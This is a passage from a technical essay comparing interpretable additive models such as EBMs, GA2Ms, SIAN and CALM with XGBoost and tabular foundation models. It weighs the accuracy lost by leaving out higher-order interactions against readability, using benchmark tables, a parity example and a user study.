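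Elo ratings show how often one model does better than another, but not by how much. TabArena also reports the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the data sets. In regression, this figure is 16.4 percent for the EBM and 11.1 percent for XGBoost. In classification, it is 22.1 percent for the EBM and 20.1 percent for XGBoost. On a typical data set, the EBM's error would therefore be roughly 6 percent higher than XGBoost's in regression and 2 to 3 percent higher in classification.

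The gap between the EBM and Kumo-Tabular is much larger, but higher-order interactions probably explain only a small part of it. XGBoost can represent interactions among many inputs, yet it is only 105 points ahead of the EBM and 598 behind Kumo-Tabular. Most of the foundation model's advantage must come from something else, such as its pretraining on other tables. A developer who could use Kumo-Tabular but chooses a readable model still gives up the whole difference in accuracy. This loss has grown since 2025, when the best models on the benchmark were neural networks and boosted trees trained on each table separately. By November 2026, tabular foundation models held the first ten places.

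### Small and noisy tables

Jia and colleagues compared six models on regression data sets from PMLB with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs. They ranked the models by absolute error on each data set and averaged the ranks.

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM (a GAM program) with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
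| Decision tree | 4.78 |

Here the EBM did better than XGBoost, though it had done worse on TabArena's regression data sets. TabDistill had chosen the EBM's four interactions, which may include groups of three inputs. PyGAM used the same interactions but ranked below plain linear regression, so how a program fits the terms can matter as much as which terms it includes.

Table size is a likely reason the results differ, given the trade-off between bias and variance that Lou and colleagues described. By a standard approximation for least squares, estimating k numbers from n rows adds about kσ²/n to the expected squared error on new rows, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Leaving out higher-order terms therefore reduces the expected error when the bias it introduces adds less squared error than estimating those terms would.

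With ten yes/no inputs, the constant, main effects and pairs need 56 coefficients. Including all 120 groups of three inputs raises this to 176. With 2,000 rows, the extra coefficients increase the expected error by 120/2,000, or 6 percent of the noise variance, so the three-input terms improve the model only if they explain more than that. With 200,000 rows, the threshold falls to 0.06 percent. Real programs limit the added error by shrinking weak terms or stopping early, but some remains, and it grows with the noise.

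The calculation may also help explain why EBMs do relatively well in classification. A yes/no output contains less information about each case than a precise measurement, so a program needs more rows to detect the same interaction. Koike studied six data sets, and even pairs made little difference on the three that were classification tasks. Adding them to an EBM raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.865 for survival on the *Titanic*, from 0.928 to 0.929 for income, and from 0.829 to 0.831 for diabetes. On California house prices, by contrast, adding pairs reduced the RMSE by 16 percent.

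### How much of a black box is low-order?

Another way to estimate the loss is to decompose a black-box model and measure how much of it the low-order components capture. Ferrere and colleagues did this for models trained on the California house prices and five other data sets. The table shows how much of the variance in each model's predictions the components reproduced. Results marked with an asterisk are for main effects alone, and the others include pairs.

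| Data set | Rows | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 86% | 88%* | 89% |
| Census income | 48,842 | 91%* | 94%* | 90%* |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 86%* | 89%* | 88%* |

The lowest figure is 85 percent. The EBM's results without an asterisk again show the estimation error, between 1 and 11 percent. The method missed more of XGBoost than of the EBM by 10 percentage points on the electrical grid data and 12 on the diabetes data. XGBoost may have larger higher-order interactions on these datasets, or its predictions may be harder to approximate for other reasons.

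Higher-order interactions that really exist in a black box don't necessarily make it more accurate, because the black box may have fitted noise. On the diabetes data, XGBoost had a predictive score of 0.74 (higher is better) and the EBM had 0.76, so what the low-order components missed in XGBoost gave it no advantage. On the electrical grid data, the neural network scored 0.98 and the EBM 0.94, so some of what an EBM leaves out there is probably useful.

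Low-order components can also reproduce a high share of the variance and still be far off on individual predictions, because the errors may be concentrated in a few cases. If the components reproduced 85 percent of the variance and all the errors occurred in 2 percent of the cases, the typical error in those cases would be 2.7 standard deviations of the model's predictions. In a medical model, those cases could be patients with a rare combination of conditions.

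### Parity

Some functions have no main effects or pairwise interactions. One example is the parity of three independent yes/no inputs that are each "yes" half of the time. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are "yes" and 0 otherwise.

| First two inputs | Third input "no" | Third input "yes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
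| Yes, yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Whatever the values of any two inputs, the output averages 0.5 over the third, so all main effects and pairwise interactions are zero. The best GA2M therefore predicts 0.5 for every case, no matter how many rows it is trained on. FAST would rank the pairs only by noise, because for every pair the average output is the same in all four cells.

The failure is complete only when each input is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If each input is "yes" 20 percent of the time, main effects and pairs account for 73 percent of the variance. The next table shows the GA2M with the smallest mean squared error when the terms are added on the original scale.

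| Inputs that are "yes" | Share of cases | True value | GA2M's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 0 | 0.03 |
| One | 38.4% | 1 | 0.87 |
| Two | 9.6% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Three | 0.8% | 1 | −1.05 |

The predictions are good for the 90 percent of cases with at most one "yes". In the rarest group, the GA2M predicts −1.05 instead of 1. This group contains only 0.8 percent of cases but accounts for half of the total squared error. On the log-odds scale, a GA2M could classify the first three groups correctly, but it would then necessarily misclassify the last group.

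Models without a limit on interactions can also fail to learn parity. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from the company Neuralk, describes a test with eight yes/no inputs and 2,000 rows. The testers flipped 5 percent of the outputs, so the highest achievable accuracy was 95.4 percent. Of ten tabular foundation models, three reached this level and a fourth reached 93.8 percent. Kumo-Tabular reached 67.4 percent, and the other five scored between 50.8 and 63.3 percent. Kumo-Tabular is still among the best models on TabArena, so parity among many inputs is probably not important in that benchmark's tables.

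### Images and text

Additive models suit tables because each column has a meaning of its own, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) argues. Swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the meaning of a pixel or a word depends on its neighbours and position. If a bird moves slightly to the left in a photograph, almost every pixel changes, but the photograph still shows the same bird. A curve for one pixel can only record whether brightness at that point makes a bird more likely.

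Text can also require interactions among more than two words. In a film review, "not" reverses the effect of "good", which is a pairwise interaction. In "not only good", "only" cancels that reversal, so the effect of the pair depends on a third word.

Hoyt and Owen found low mean dimensions for a network that recognises handwritten digits, which seems to suggest otherwise, but low mean dimensions leave room for large higher-order interactions. Their calculation also treats the pixels as independent, so it mostly describes the network's behaviour on images that look nothing like digits.

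The bird photographs in the INSTASHAP study are more direct evidence, because the additive models, even with interactions, correctly identified far fewer of them than the neural network did. Even if pairs were enough, people could not read the result, because even a small image of 784 pixels, like those of the digits, has 306,936 pairs of pixels.

### Terms with three or more inputs

One way to recover lost accuracy on tabular data is to add a few interactions among three or more inputs. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) first train an ordinary neural network and measure how strongly groups of inputs interact in it. They consider a larger group only if enough of the smaller groups inside it interact, which avoids testing every combination. They then train an additive model, called a SIAN, with a small neural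 network for each selected group.

They limited the groups to one, two, three or five inputs and compared the results. The first five rows show mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last two show AUC, where higher is better.

| Data set | 1 input | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of appliances | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
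| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

Adding pairs gave most of the improvement on the bicycle, housing, wine, intensive-care and Higgs data. On the appliance energy data, the simplest model was the most accurate and the ordinary neural network was the least accurate, as one would expect if the more flexible models fitted noise.

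The ordinary network was more accurate than every SIAN on the song and Higgs data. Part of the SIAN's shortfall comes from how it fits its terms, because NODE-GAM, which uses trees and contains only pairs, was more accurate than the SIAN with groups of five on both datasets. NODE-GAM had an error of 0.806 on the songs and an AUC of 0.811 on the Higgs data. Enouen and Liu's own results therefore cast doubt on their conclusion that these data contain important interactions among more than five inputs.

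A fairer test changes the highest order of interaction but keeps the type of model the same. When Enouen and Liu extended NODE-GAM from pairs to groups of three, its error on California house prices fell 21 percent, from 0.222 to 0.175. On wine quality, it fell 5 percent, from 0.521 to 0.496. Stopping at pairs therefore made the house-price model clearly less accurate, although it was still more accurate than the ordinary neural network.

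These larger terms are hard to display. One of them combined latitude, longitude and census-block population. Enouen and Liu showed it as maps of three regions at two population levels, with a different colour scale in each panel. The maps suggest that a high population goes with higher prices on the rural northern coast but not in Los Angeles or San Francisco, where the census divides the land into smaller blocks. They show only two of the many possible population levels. With 30 inputs, there are also 4,060 possible groups of three, compared with 435 pairs.

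### Curves that depend on a condition

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes the conditionally additive local model (CALM), which can represent some interactions among more than two inputs without surfaces. A CALM can have several curves for the same input and uses simple conditions on other inputs to choose between them. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. With two conditions, such as working day and year, a single curve can express an interaction among three inputs.

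The program first trains a black box, by default XGBoost. For each input that interacts strongly in the black box, it looks for conditions that divide the cases into groups, so that the input's effect is nearly the same within each group. It keeps the most useful divisions and then fits all the curves to the original data. To find the conditions, it changes one input while keeping the others fixed, as partial dependence does, so it can again create unrealistic combinations when inputs are correlated.

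On artificial data in which the signs of two inputs determined the curve for a third, an EBM with pairs reached an R² of 0.711 and CALM reached 0.990. The test favored CALM because the function consisted of the kind of conditional curves that CALM fits.

On 24 real data sets, CALM was more accurate than an EBM without pairs on 11 and about equal on 13. Compared with an EBM with pairs, it was more accurate on 1, about equal on 12 and less accurate on 11. For most of these data sets, any benefit from larger interactions was therefore too small to outweigh the loss of the surfaces. CALM did need less to display, adding about 8 curves to a GAM on average, while the EBM with pairs added about 15 surfaces.

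Allowing more conditions per curve makes CALM more accurate but harder to read. On regression data sets where XGBoost was more accurate than a GAM, CALM closed a median of 17 percent of the gap with one condition, 37 percent with two and 49 percent with three. The median number of interactions a reader has to consider roughly doubled at each step, from 1.9 to 4.5 to 9.6.

A CALM's curves can also be misleading on their own. In the bicycle model, the temperature curve changes between 6 and 7 am, so moving the hour across this point changes the prediction by an additional 36 to 334 rentals that the hour curve does not show. The plot marks the point with a dotted line and shows the direction of the jump with an arrow, but not its exact size. An input that interacts with many others can have many such lines.

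In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54 percent of questions about the effect of the hour when they used CALM's plots, and 34 percent when they used the curve and heat maps of a GA2M. The participants ranged from beginners to experts in machine learning, and the experts also did better with CALM. All participants saw the two models in the same order, so practice may have affected the results.
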